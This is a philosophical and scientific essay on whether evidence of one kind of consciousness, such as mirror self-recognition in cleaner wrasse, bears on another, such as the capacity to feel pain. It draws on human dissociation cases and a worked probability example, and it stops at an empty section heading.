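# Whether evidence about one component of consciousness supports claims about others

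## The claim that visual awareness says nothing about pain

The cleaner wrasse (*Labroides dimidiatus*) is a small marine fish that eats parasites and dead tissue off larger fish. It is one of the few animals that have reportedly passed the mirror test, along with chimpanzees, bottlenose dolphins, Asian elephants and magpies. In the usual version, the mark test, an experimenter puts a coloured mark on a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror, then watches whether it uses its reflection to find the mark and touch or rub it. An animal that does so shows mirror self-recognition, meaning that it treats the reflection as itself. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, reported that all 14 newly tested wrasse scraped their throats after receiving a brown mark there, but only when a mirror was present.

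Does this have any bearing on whether a wrasse can feel pain? Biologists have argued about fish pain for more than twenty years. Nobody disputes that bony fish have nociceptors, the receptors that respond to tissue damage. The dispute is over whether the fish's reaction comes with an experience that hurts, or is mere nociception, the detection of damage and the reaction to it, which can run without any experience. Most of those who have joined the debate are unsure. Of 43 published responses to Brian Key's 2016 article *Why fish do not feel pain*, 83% took no firm stance, by the count of Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*

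Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery, biologists at the University of Guelph in Canada, argue that seeing and feeling pain are different kinds of experience, and that evidence of the first in an animal is little or no evidence of the second. They therefore think it is a mistake to infer that a fish can feel pain because it recognizes itself in a mirror. Some authors, however, have taken the intelligence of fish as sufficient evidence that they have feelings. In 2026 Masanori Kohda, one of the wrasse researchers, predicted in ScienceAlert's *This Tiny Fish Passed an Intelligence Test That Once Distinguished Great Apes* that the latest mirror findings would affect animal welfare.

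### Kinds of consciousness, and two senses of "sentience"

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and compared it to a concept used by seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence, who had a single word for heat and temperature. They ran into paradoxes because one instrument ranked source A above source B and another ranked B above A. Arguments about animal minds risk the same confusion whenever a premise is about one sort of consciousness and the conclusion is about another.

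Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be the creature. Block thought that one could not define it without circularity and could only point to examples, such as seeing, smelling and having a pain. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, contrast experiences such as smelling fresh bread with bodily processes that are not experiences, such as nail growth and the pancreas's release of insulin.

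A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block's example is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On his reading, the person was phenomenally conscious of the drill all along but access conscious of it only from noon. It remains contested whether the two kinds of consciousness ever separate like this. Liad Mudrik and colleagues called the distinction conceptually confused in 2025, and Phillips (2026), in *In defense of a distinction*, replied that a state could at least conceivably meet one condition and fail the other. This matters for work on animals because researchers can study experience only through what it allows a creature to do or report, and animals cannot report in words.

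Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as distinct from the outside world, and it comes in grades. The lowest may be just registering which changes in one's sensory input come from one's own movements. A higher grade is awareness of one's body as a lasting object, which an animal plausibly needs to pass the mirror test. A still higher grade is awareness of oneself as the subject of a stream of experiences. In everyday speech, people often reserve the word "consciousness" for this reflective kind, which Browning and Veit think is why the mirror test is popularly seen as the key test for consciousness in general. But an animal could fail every test of self-reflection and still see, smell and feel pain.

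Affect covers states such as pain, fear, hunger and pleasure, which evaluate something as good or bad for the creature. Their positive or negative character is called valence. Rats will enter a cold chamber to drink a sugar solution, and will tolerate more cold for a sweeter drink, so they are weighing a positive valence against a negative one. This behavior alone does not settle whether they feel either. Human research suggests that some affect is unconscious. In one possible case, thirsty people drank more after subliminal exposure to happy faces than to angry ones. Felt affect, the kind that the subject consciously experiences, is therefore a narrower category than affect.

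The word "sentience" causes the most trouble because, as Browning and Birch (2022) explain in *Animal sentience*, it can mean phenomenal consciousness of any kind (the broad sense) or only the capacity for felt affect (the narrow sense). A creature that saw colours but never felt anything as good or bad would be sentient only in the broad sense. David Chalmers has imagined such beings, as complex as people, and calls them "Vulcans". In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that anything with a human-like range of behaviour could be conscious without felt affect, but thinks the possibility worth considering for animals with simpler nervous systems. Mason and Lavery use the narrow sense because debates about fish pain are about felt affect.

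### Two maps of experience

A component of consciousness is a kind of experience that can be present or absent separately, such as visual awareness, bodily awareness or pain. The number of components depends on how finely consciousness is divided. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) divides it coarsely, into five dimensions. Birch and colleagues reject the idea of ranking species on a single scale of consciousness, like the one clinicians use for patients in coma and related states. They write that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". They argue that each species instead has a profile, with a separate position on each dimension.

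| Dimension | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | The detail of conscious perception, one sense at a time | Elephants probably have richer experiences of smell than humans, and less detailed visual ones |
| Evaluative richness | The range and fineness of experiences with valence | An animal may respond to every small change in its state, or only to large ones |
| Unity | How far experiences at one moment belong to a single perspective | Birds lack the corpus callosum, the tract that joins the two halves of a mammal's cortex, so their experience may be less unified |
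| Temporality | How far experiences join up over time | People see leaves moving in the wind, where a less integrated mind might have a series of stills |
| Selfhood | Awareness of oneself as distinct from the world | A magpie finds on its own body a mark that it saw in a mirror |

There is nothing special about using five dimensions. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* (Hansen, 2024) lists rival schemes with four, eight and ten, some of them made for patients rather than animals. Birch and colleagues themselves allow their dimensions to be divided further. Visual richness, for example, can be divided into how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it can notice, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories.

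They place the mark test under selfhood, where they discuss the wrasse, and pain under evaluative richness. They draw no conclusion from this about what a researcher may infer from one to the other. They require the dimensions to be conceptually distinct, so that nobody describes one thing twice, but they don't require them to be uncorrelated. If two dimensions rose together across species, that would be "an interesting result, not a problem", and they suggest that temporality and selfhood may do so.

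Mason and Lavery's map instead has three levels, one inside another. The widest is phenomenal consciousness, which contains access consciousness, which in turn contains the higher-order kinds, such as self-awareness and the reliving of past events. The boundaries are blurred because each level probably comes in degrees. Components such as sight and pain each run separately through all three levels. Pain can occur at the first level as a bare experience, at the second as something the creature can report ("pain is present"), and at the third as an object of reflection ("I know that I feel pain"). Dashed lines show that several components can bind together, as when someone recognises a thing by its look and smell at once.

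Birch and colleagues treat selfhood as one more dimension of consciousness, alongside perception and evaluation, whereas Mason and Lavery treat it as a level that any component may or may not reach. On Mason and Lavery's account, an animal such as the wrasse could reach that level in sight and bodily awareness but lack the component for pain. A mirror test could therefore reveal a great deal about the level an animal's consciousness reaches and still leave open which kinds of experience the animal has.

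### The argument

Set out in steps, Mason and Lavery's argument runs as follows.

1. The components of consciousness are dissociable: one can be absent while another is present.
2. If two components are dissociable, evidence for one is little or no evidence for the other.
3. Passing the mirror test is evidence of visual awareness and bodily awareness only.
4. So passing the mirror test does not show that an animal has felt affect, such as pain.

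The first premise rests on evidence that people who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex can still feel pain, and that people who cannot feel pain can still see, hear and enjoy things. The third premise rests on an analysis of what the mirror test requires. To recognise itself, the animal has to notice that the movements it sees in the mirror match the movements it feels itself making, an ability called kinaesthetic-visual matching. This takes sight, proprioception (the sense of the position and motion of one's own body) and enough intelligence to notice the match, but it doesn't require any experience that feels good or bad.

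Mason and Lavery accept the wrasse result as "strong evidence" of both visual and bodily awareness, and hold that it refutes the view that fish have no experiences. They also treat fish as sentient in their own work, as a precaution. They object only to the inference from visual and bodily awareness to pain.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which they state first cautiously and then without qualification. They first write that evidence for one component "tells us little (and perhaps nothing at all)" about the others. A few lines later, they write that mirror self-recognition "does not reveal anything at all" about an animal's capacity for pain. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-three chance that wrasse feel pain, and then learns of the mirror result. If the result is weak evidence of pain, the chance should rise somewhat, and several such results might together raise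 it considerably. If it is no evidence, the chance must stay at one in three, no matter how many fish pass the test or how often.

Step 4 as it stands requires only the weaker version, since weak evidence does not show that a conclusion is true. The stronger version requires more than dissociability. Two components are dissociable if one sometimes occurs without the other, even if they usually occur together. Mason and Lavery's caption to their diagram calls the components "independent, dissociable", as though the two words meant the same thing. They cite Birch and colleagues for the separation of perception from evaluation, but that framework leaves open whether the two occur together in nature.

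The stronger version is also hard to reconcile with Mason and Lavery's interpretation of the wrasse result. Some people deny that fish feel pain because they think a fish brain cannot produce any experience at all. If the mirror result shows that fish do have some experience, it removes that reason for denying pain, and so it is at least slightly relevant to whether fish feel pain.

### Why affect is the component that people ask about

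The same argument could be made about smell, but it would attract little interest, because little depends on whether a fish consciously smells. For many ethicists, however, felt affect decides whether an animal counts morally at all. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, and Peter Singer argued that the capacity for suffering or enjoyment is the only defensible boundary of concern for others' interests. Utilitarians would be expected to hold this view, since for them the sum of happiness is what matters, so it is more telling that philosophers with other starting points reach the same conclusion. Godfrey-Smith discusses two of them. Christine Korsgaard builds on Kant and on the idea that creatures choose their own good, and Martha Nussbaum on the injustice of thwarting a creature's strivings, yet each restricts her claim to animals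 that can feel pleasure and pain.

Godfrey-Smith also describes broad sentientism, the view that any felt experience is enough for a being's interests to deserve moral consideration. Narrow sentientism requires the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. On the broad view, a wrasse that consciously sees qualifies, so the mirror result matters morally even if it is not evidence of pain. Mason and Lavery's argument therefore has its full practical force only for those who hold the narrow view.

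Animal welfare law mostly favours the narrow sense of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The European Union's Lisbon Treaty obliges member states to pay full regard to animals' welfare requirements because animals are sentient beings. Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006 covers vertebrates, and ministers can extend it to an invertebrate group on scientific evidence that its members are "capable of experiencing pain or suffering". Evidence that crabs see consciously would not meet that condition. The Australian Capital Territory's law uses looser wording, describing animals that "subjectively feel and perceive the world around them", but Browning and Birch judge that debates over such laws are generally about the capacity for valenced experience. Marian Dawkins, a biologist who studies animal welfare, instead defends an account of welfare in which sentience plays no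 part, partly because she thinks her colleagues move too quickly from finding an affective state to assuming that the animal feels it.

Her worry points to a gap in the available methods. Researchers have good ways of telling conscious from unconscious vision in humans. In backward masking, for instance, they show a picture and immediately follow it with another, so that the first affects the viewer without being seen. In 2021 a group used this technique to separate two kinds of visual processing in macaques. Browning and Birch write that there is no equivalent for affect. An inference from seeing to feeling would therefore be very useful to welfare science, if it were sound.

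## People who lose one component of experience and keep another

The argument's first premise is that the components of consciousness are dissociable. The evidence comes from people who lack one kind of experience because of an injury, an illness or an inherited condition. Mason and Lavery's examples include blind people, people who cannot feel pain, and people who have lost conscious smell but can still taste and still feel pain from irritant vapours. They also cite some people with damage to the cortex or the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, who lose touch and the sense of where their limbs are but keep all other kinds of experience.

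### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, a person has one component but lacks another. This shows that the first does not require the second, at least in that person at that time. It doesn't show that the two rely on different mechanisms, because the missing one may demand more of a mechanism they share. For example, a tired person may fail at long division but still manage addition. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which another case shows the opposite pattern. If somebody else could do long division but not addition, the difficulty of long division could not explain both cases.

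The direction of a dissociation also matters. Only people who can see but cannot feel pain are counterexamples to the inference from sight to pain. Blind people who feel pain show that pain doesn't imply sight, but nobody in the debate about fish claims that it does. The first premise therefore depends mostly on evidence from the very small number of people who cannot feel pain.

Even in a double dissociation, where each component can be lost without the other, both may still depend on a general capacity for experience. In the same brain, damage to the visual cortex can take away sight alone, while general anaesthesia can take away both sight and pain.

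### Sight without pain

In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006) studied six children from three families in northern Pakistan, aged 4 to 14, who had never felt pain anywhere in their bodies. The researchers had first learned of another child, a ten-year-old street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals, but he died after jumping off a roof before they could examine him. All six children in the study had badly bitten their lips or tongues early in life, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. When examiners squeezed their Achilles tendons, pressed a thumbnail into their fingertips and took blood samples, the children felt it but did not describe any of it as painful or unpleasant. They had normal sight and hearing, and they could feel touch, tickling, warmth, cold and the position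 of their limbs. The older children had learned when other people expect pain, and acted hurt after football tackles.

The cause was a fault in a single gene, SCN9A, which carries the instructions for a sodium channel abundant in nociceptors. Cox and colleagues put normal and faulty versions of the channel into cultured human cells, and found that cells with the faulty versions passed no more current than cells without the channel. They thought the children's nociceptors most likely could not send signals, though they could not rule out a fault in the brain as well.

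If the fault lies in the nerves, these children lack the input for pain but may still have a brain that could produce it. *Case Report*, on neuropathic pain (pain that arises from the nerves themselves), describes a 37-year-old woman with this condition who had burned herself and broken bones in childhood without pain. After giving birth, she developed symptoms that she readily calls pain. This suggests that she had the capacity for pain all along, just as a person with damaged retinas may still have a working visual cortex.

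This makes the condition a poor model for a fish without pain. The doubt about fish concerns their brains, not their nociceptors, whereas the Pakistani children probably have suitable brains that receive no nociceptive signals. The children can see without ever having felt pain, which refutes any strict rule that whatever sees must also feel pain, but doesn't show that a brain able to produce visual experience can be unable to produce pain.

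They also do not show that sight can exist without felt affect of any kind. Zhang, Sharif and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity*, interviewed and examined five adults with a different inherited form of the condition, four of them from one extended family. All five reported a full range of emotions, including painful ones. Zhang and colleagues add that people with the SCN9A form, and with a third form caused by the gene NTRK1, can also feel emotional pain. Mason and Lavery apply their premise to felt affect in general, but none of their four groups consists of people who can see but feel nothing good or bad. We have to use thought experiments, such as Chalmers's Vulcans, to consider what such people would be like.

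The same patients are also evidence against treating "dissociable" and "independent" as the same idea. Cox and colleagues reported in 2006 that the children's other senses were intact, but later research found that people with the SCN9A form cannot smell. They lose both senses through one fault because pain and smell depend on the same channel. In a family that carries the mutation, a child who can smell can therefore very probably feel pain, so one ability is excellent evidence for the other even though the experiences are very different.

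Sight and pain are also connected. *Focus on pain in the blind* (Mancini, 2013) summarises experiments by Hocine Slimani and colleagues, who found that people blind from birth feel heat and cold as painful at milder temperatures than sighted people do, and rate painful laser pulses as more intense. They were no better than sighted people at noticing harmless warmth or coolness. The pattern was the same among Italians and Danes. A second study, *Pain Perception Is Increased in Congenital but Not Late Onset Blindness* (Slimani, Danti and colleagues, 2014), found that people who had gone blind later responded to pain much as sighted people did. Growing up without sight seems to change how sensitivity to pain develops. Knowing that a person has been blind from birth therefore makes it possible to guess their pain threshold slightly better.

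### Feeling without seeing the cause

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, leaves people blind in part or all of their visual field. Some of them can still respond correctly to things they say they cannot see, an ability called blindsight. When experimenters make them guess, they can tell an O from an X, or a moving stimulus from a still one. According to the survey *Unconscious knowledge*, some can also reach for an object with a suitable grip or steer round obstacles while walking. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* recounts how the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz gave patients what he called commentary keys, which they pressed after each guess to indicate whether they had seen anything. This let him score their accuracy and their reported experience separately.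 In type I blindsight patients report no awareness at all, while in type II they report a non-visual awareness of something.

People with blindsight process visual information without the experience of seeing it. This alone does not show that one kind of experience can survive the loss of another, but researchers can test for that by showing them an emotional stimulus they cannot consciously see and asking what they feel.

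The first evidence came unexpectedly in 1997, when a researcher at a laboratory in Tilburg showed faces to the blind side of a man known as GY during a break in experiments on hearing and vision. GY, who had been blind on his right side since an accident at the age of seven, could guess at better than chance whether the faces were happy, sad, angry or frightened. Sceptics suggested that he had learned telltale features, such as wide eyes, from seeing the same faces on his sighted side. But *From affective blindsight to emotional consciousness* (Celeghin, de Gelder and Tamietto, 2015) counts more than 20 patients with this ability, called affective blindsight, including two with no sighted side to learn from. *Affective blindsight* (Hamm, Weike and colleagues, 2003) reports that one such man, blind across his whole visual field, acquired a conditioned fear response to a visual signal. However,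 patients cannot guess whose face it is, or whether it is a man's or a woman's, and they fail with complex scenes such as a house on fire.

Unseen expressions also make patients' pupils widen and their facial muscles begin to copy the expression. Celeghin and colleagues say that patients usually don't feel anything, and think this is because people rarely notice such bodily changes when they can't connect them with a cause. A preference doesn't prove that someone feels anything either. They mention a patient who had lost the sense of taste through brain damage and could not tell a sweet drink from a salty one. The patient reported no feeling about either drink but consistently chose the sweet one.

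In one clear exception, Anders, Birbaumer and colleagues (2004), in *Parietal somatosensory association cortex mediates affective blindsight*, presented a visual stimulus in the blind field of partly blind patients before and after pairing it with an unpleasant event, and scanned their brains each time. After the pairing, the patients reported a more negative feeling when the stimulus appeared, although they could not see it. Activity also rose in cortical areas that process bodily sensation, and patients with more of this activity reported stronger feelings and startled more.

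*When seeing outweighs feeling*, a follow-up with nine patients by Anders, Eippert and colleagues, compared the two sides of the visual field. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the patients saw a picture of a face that was sometimes followed by a scream. Later, the face alone made them blink harder at a burst of noise, a standard measure of startle. The face increased startle by about the same amount on either side, but the patients reported significantly less negative feeling when they could see it. The researchers tentatively suggest that full visual processing allows part of the prefrontal cortex to dampen the feeling.

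These experiments are the best human evidence that an unpleasant feeling can occur without visual awareness of its cause. The patients were few, and all of them could see normally in the rest of their visual field, so none was without visual experience. The experiments also show feeling without visual awareness, which matters less for the wrasse than visual awareness without feeling would. A more useful result for work on animals is that startle was equal even when feeling was not, so startle alone cannot measure how bad something feels. Activity in the amygdala, a structure closely involved in fear, does not look like a better guide. Diano, Celeghin and colleagues (2017), in *Amygdala Response to Emotional Stimuli without Awareness*, think it well established that the amygdala responds to emotional pictures people cannot see, but they found that this response was weaker than the response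 to visible pictures in some studies, equal in others and stronger in others.

Whether an unseen angry or frightened face can produce a feeling with no conditioning beforehand was still unknown when Celeghin and colleagues wrote.

### The sensory and the affective side of pain

A person can lose one component of pain and keep another. Some patients on morphine have told their doctors that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it so much. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in 1978 that this conflicts with two things most people believe, that pain is something we mind and that a person who thinks they are in pain is in pain. If both are true, the patients mind a pain that they say they do not mind.

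In *Minding Mammals*, Shriver (2006) resolves the conflict by distinguishing two pathways that carry pain signals through the brain. The lateral pathway, which includes the somatosensory cortex, processes a pain's location, type and intensity. The medial pathway determines how unpleasant the pain is. An important part of it is the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), on the inner surface of each hemisphere towards the front. The medial pathway has far more opiate receptors than the lateral one, which would explain why morphine relieves the unpleasantness of pain more than the sensation. Patients gave much the same reports after surgeons destroyed their ACC as the patients on morphine did.

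Markus Ploner and colleagues described the opposite pattern in 1999, in a man with damage to the somatosensory cortex. When they applied a painful stimulus, he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling from somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. The feeling grew with the strength of the stimulus, but he could not say what sort of feeling it was or exactly where it was. Shriver treats this case as completing a double dissociation. It is weak evidence for one, because it involves only one patient and he still had some idea of where the feeling came from.

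Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnosis to produce part of the same split in healthy volunteers, who put their hands in moderately painful water at 47°C. When the hypnotist suggested that the water was more unpleasant, the volunteers rated it as more unpleasant but no more intense. When the hypnotist suggested that the sensation was stronger, both ratings rose. This is a single dissociation, because unpleasantness changed without intensity but not the reverse. One would expect this if the brain works out how unpleasant a pain is partly from how strong it is. Brain scans fitted the two-pathway account. In the 1997 study, activity in the ACC followed the volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness, and a later study found that activity in the primary somatosensory cortex followed ratings of intensity.

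Shriver wants to know whether other mammals suffer, and the evidence for that has to come from their behaviour. Perry Fuchs's group at the University of Texas at Arlington tied off a spinal nerve in rats to make one hind paw oversensitive, then put them in a box with a dark half and a light half. Rats prefer the dark, but these rats received painful stimulation on the oversensitive paw in the dark half and on the normal paw in the light half, and they began to spend much more time in the light. After the experimenters damaged the ACC, the rats spent about as much time in the dark as they had before the nerve injury, though they still pulled their paws away when stimulated.

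Dong and colleagues found a similar result in monkeys in 1996. In one task, the monkeys earned food by holding down a button while a device heated their skin. They could stop the heat by letting go, but then they lost the food. In another task, they earned food by pressing a button when the heat dropped from a painful to a harmless level. After damage to an area that supplies the medial pathway, they stopped letting go to escape the heat, but they could still tell painful heat from harmless heat.

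These animals behaved like people who feel pain and don't mind it. But the experiments measure avoidance, and a rat cannot say that it doesn't mind. Shriver notes that even a spinal cord cut off from the brain can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus. Still, other mammals have an anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), the brain area that human patients seem to need in order to mind pain, and the experiments show that damaging it has a comparable effect. Shriver concludes that it is reasonable to believe that other mammals suffer, though not certain. Fish, birds and reptiles have no neocortex and therefore no ACC, but Shriver thinks it would be premature to infer that they have nothing with the same function.

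Because people can sense pain without minding it, a sceptic can demand even stricter evidence about fish. Even if a wrasse consciously sensed damage to its fin, and could tell where it was and how severe, it might not mind. But researchers could also use this distinction to guide their search, by looking for a region of a fish's brain whose loss abolishes learned avoidance but leaves reflexes intact.

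### Three explanations of pain asymbolia

In August 1927 a 73-year-old woman, Anna H., entered the university clinic in Vienna after a suspected stroke. *Die Schmerzasymbolie* (Jahn and Steinberg, 2020) retells her case from the reports that Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel published in 1928. The doctors pricked, struck and pinched her, held a flame to her finger and burned magnesium wire in front of her eyes. She noticed everything they did, but at most she jerked an arm or a leg for a moment. She rubbed the place, sometimes laughed, and offered them another part of her body. She told them that it had hurt but had also done her good, and she thanked them. She stayed just as friendly when they threatened her with a knife and a hammer, and she injured herself with needles and tweezers, apparently out of curiosity. Schilder and Stengel called the condition pain asymbolia. She died three months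 later, and the autopsy showed damage in the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. By 1930 Schilder had collected eleven cases.

Most of these patients, including Anna H., also had aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. This is a problem for the claim that they felt pain without minding it, which depends partly on what they said.

Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six more patients in 1988. None had lost basic sensation, and all could recognise a stimulus as painful. But they did not pull away from it, and their emotional reactions were missing or inappropriate. They also did not react to threatening gestures, and five ignored spoken threats. All six had damage that included the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside each hemisphere. In one patient the damage was confined to the rear of the insula and the cortex next to it, which suggests damage there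 may be enough to cause the condition. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* (Bergeron, Obaid and colleagues, 2021) puts the total number of reported cases at about 30.

The traditional explanation is that asymbolic pain is no longer unpleasant. The neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that the damage disconnects the sensory cortex from the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion, so the patient has the sensation without the emotional response. If that is right, people with asymbolia have conscious sensation without felt affect, which is good evidence that the two are separate components.

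The philosopher Colin Klein thinks that the patients have lost something more general, their care for their own bodies. Their response to threats supports his view. They stayed calm when they saw a raised hammer, and the loss of pain's unpleasantness does not explain this, because the hammer had not hurt them yet. Schilder noticed this too, and thought the condition could even be called "danger asymbolia". A comparison with lobotomy also supports Klein's view. Surgeons have used lobotomy as a last resort against chronic pain, and patients said afterwards that the pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them. However, their automatic reactions to painful stimuli were normal or even exaggerated, whereas asymbolic patients hardly react. Losing the distress of pain therefore does not seem to be enough to produce asymbolia.

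In *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* (2020), the philosopher Philip Gerrans describes asymbolia as detachment from one's own experience. On his account, the patient feels a pain in her body but does not feel that it is hers. This resembles depersonalization, a disorder in which people feel cut off from their own thoughts and sensations. Gerrans proposes that the brain predicts that damage to the body will cause distress. When the distress does not come, the failed prediction makes the pain seem to belong to somebody else. Gerrans traces this to low activity in the front part of the insula.

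Gerrans (2024) acknowledges in *Pain suffering and the self* that the damage in asymbolia is at the back of the insula, which is also a difficulty for the traditional explanation. If the front of the insula helps to produce distress, as brain scans suggest, then damage there should be what causes patients to lose their distress. Gerrans's revised account has several levels. The back of the insula combines signals from inside the body, including nociceptive ones, into a basic sense of being a body. The front connects this sense with emotion and with what the person knows about themselves. In this account, asymbolia is a failure at the first level and depersonalization is a failure at the second.

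Gerrans also rejects the idea that the sensory and affective sides of pain are separate modules. Its defenders argue for a double dissociation, in which asymbolia is sensation without distress and some chronic pain is distress with little sensory input. Gerrans replies that the two sides depend on each other across a wider range of conditions, and that damage shows how one connected system can go wrong.

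The three explanations have different consequences for the first premise. Only the traditional one treats asymbolia as a loss of felt affect alone. On Klein's account, the patient has lost an attitude to her whole body, and it is less clear whether or how her pain feels different. On Gerrans's account, distress depends on how the brain represents the self, so bodily self-awareness could be relevant to pain after all. The mirror test is supposed to be evidence of bodily self-awareness, but its connection to Gerrans's account is weak. The bodily self he has in mind is built from signals such as temperature, fatigue and tissue damage, whereas a wrasse in front of a mirror has to match what it sees with how it moves. The dispute is unlikely to end soon, because only about 30 patients are known and many of them cannot speak normally.

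### From patients to species

All these people have human brains and are conscious in many other ways. Anna H. felt no distress at a flame, but she was curious, amused and polite. The patients with blindsight could hear the experimenter's questions. Their injuries left in place whatever general capacity for experience a human brain has, so these cases cannot show whether a creature that never had the capacity for pain could have conscious sight.

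Most of them also lost a component after their brains had developed with it. An adult may still benefit from what the lost component did while the rest of the brain was growing. Blindness is a small example of why timing matters, since people become more sensitive to pain if they are born blind but not if they go blind later. People with congenital insensitivity to pain are closer to the case required for the argument about fish, because they never had ordinary pain. But the fault is probably in their nerves, and at least one of them turned out to be capable of pain.

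The main difficulty is that an injury can separate two traits that always occur together across species. Some people have lost only the left arm and others only the right, which is a perfect double dissociation. Still, no species of ape has only one arm, and anyone who sees an ape's right arm can be almost certain that it has a left one, because the same process of development builds both. Sight and felt affect may be related like this, or they may be like wings and fur, which bats have together and most other animals have separately or not at all. We would see the same dissociations in human patients in either case.

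## Whether separable components can be evidence for each other

Two components can be separable and still be evidence for each other. Human patients can lose sight without losing the ability to feel pain, and vice versa. Height and weight are separable in the same way, since some people are tall and light, and others are short and heavy. Learning that a stranger is two metres tall should still raise one's estimate of his weight.

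Mason and Lavery's second premise rules out separable components being evidence for each other. Let V be the claim that an animal has visual awareness, and A the claim that it has felt affect, such as pain. V and A are statistically independent if learning that one is true does not change the probability of the other at all. One patient with visual awareness but no felt affect, and another with the reverse, are enough to establish that the components are dissociable. But no list of such patients could establish that V and A are independent unless somebody also counted the cases with both components and the cases with neither.

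### Two things "evidence" can mean

Evidence E is relevant to A if learning E changes the probability of A, that is, if P(A given E) differs from P(A). E supports A if it raises that probability.

"Evidence" also has a more demanding sense. In *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, Roche and Shogenji distinguish evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from evidence that leaves it probable enough to accept, meaning above some threshold between 0.5 and 1. Suppose a biologist won't say that an animal feels pain until the probability passes 0.9, and a new experiment raises it from 0.35 to 0.58. The biologist can truthfully say that the experiment doesn't show that the animal feels pain, but not that it reveals nothing about whether the animal does. Only the claim that it reveals nothing, which matches Mason and Lavery's stronger wording about the mirror test, requires independence.

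### A worked example

Suppose sight (V) and felt affect (A) both depend on a common factor, C, a general capacity for experience. The numbers here are invented to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured the real ones. The probability that an animal has C is 0.5. If it has C, the probability of V is 0.8 and the probability of A is 0.7, and having one doesn't change the probability of the other. If it lacks C, it has neither V nor A.

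In a group of 100 species that fits these numbers, 50 have the common factor. Of these, 40 see consciously and 35 have felt affect. Since the two are independent within the 50, 28 species have both, 12 have only conscious sight, 7 have only felt affect, and 3 have only experiences of some other kind. The remaining 50 species have no experience at all. Conscious sight and felt affect are doubly dissociable here, and 19 species have one without the other.

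The probability that a species picked at random from the 100 has felt affect is 0.35. If we learn that it sees, we can rule out the 60 species that don't. Of the remaining 40, 28 have felt affect, so the probability doubles to 0.7.

In practice nobody learns for certain that an animal sees consciously. Suppose instead that 60% of the seeing species pass a behavioural test, and 10% of the others pass it by some unconscious route. Suppose also that the test bears on affect only through sight. Then 24 of the 40 seeing species and 6 of the 60 others pass, so a species that passes has a 0.8 probability of seeing. The probability that it has felt affect is 0.7 if it sees and 7 in 60, or about 0.12, if it doesn't. Its overall probability of felt affect is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 0.58. For a species that fails the test, the probability of felt affect drops to 0.25.

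The probability changes only because of uncertainty about C. Someone already certain that the species had the common factor would have started at 0.7, because 35 of those 50 species have felt affect. Learning that the species sees would leave the probability at 0.7, because 28 of the 40 that see have felt affect. The table repeats the calculation for people who start with different opinions about C.

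| Probability of C at the start | Probability of felt affect at the start | After the animal passes the test | After learning for certain that it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The final column never rises above 0.7. More successes on tests of this kind would bring a doubter closer to that figure, but they could not take anyone past it, because they can establish at most that the animal has the common factor. Going higher requires evidence about affect in particular. The ceiling may also be much lower than 0.7. Someone who thinks that only one in ten animals with experience has felt affect would move from 0.05 to 0.1 on learning that an animal sees. This doubles the probability but could fairly be called little evidence.

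### Who should change their mind

The second premise therefore holds against people who already grant that an animal is conscious, and fails against people who doubt it. This is why the human cases make it so persuasive. Learning that a patient is sighted hardly changes a doctor's estimate of the probability that the patient can feel pain, because blind people can feel pain too and the doctor never doubted that the patient was conscious. Practically all waking humans have the common factor, which puts them in the bottom row of the table. Fish belong in that row only for people who have already settled whether fish have any experience.

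Many researchers have come close to settling whether many animals are conscious. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, notes that 536 scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which was meant to capture growing scientific acceptance that they are. Those who already think fish are almost certainly conscious can learn little about whether fish feel pain from mirror test results.

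Mason and Lavery think the wrasse result refutes the sceptics about fish experience. Early versions of the sceptics' argument held that every kind of experience requires the six-layered cortex found in mammals, which fish lack. The argument counts equally against birds, whose cortex is not layered, and reptiles, whose cortex has three layers. It gives the same reason for denying that fish experience sight, smell or pain, so a sceptic who accepts that fish have visual experience can no longer use it to deny that they feel pain.

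Mason and Lavery take the same position on other experiments. They write that if fish passed a suitable test of working memory, or of memory for past events, the result would count against the view that fish have no awareness, but would not help anyone interested in pain. It would, however, help a sceptic of the kind just described.

Most participants in the debate are unsure, and how much they should learn from a result depends on why they are unsure. For example, two biologists might each put the probability of fish pain at 0.35. One doubts whether fish have experiences at all, but thinks that if they do, they probably feel pain. The other is sure that fish consciously see and smell, but doubts whether anything feels bad to them. Given the same mirror result, the first should move to about 0.58 and the second should stay at 0.35.

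### When support passes along a chain

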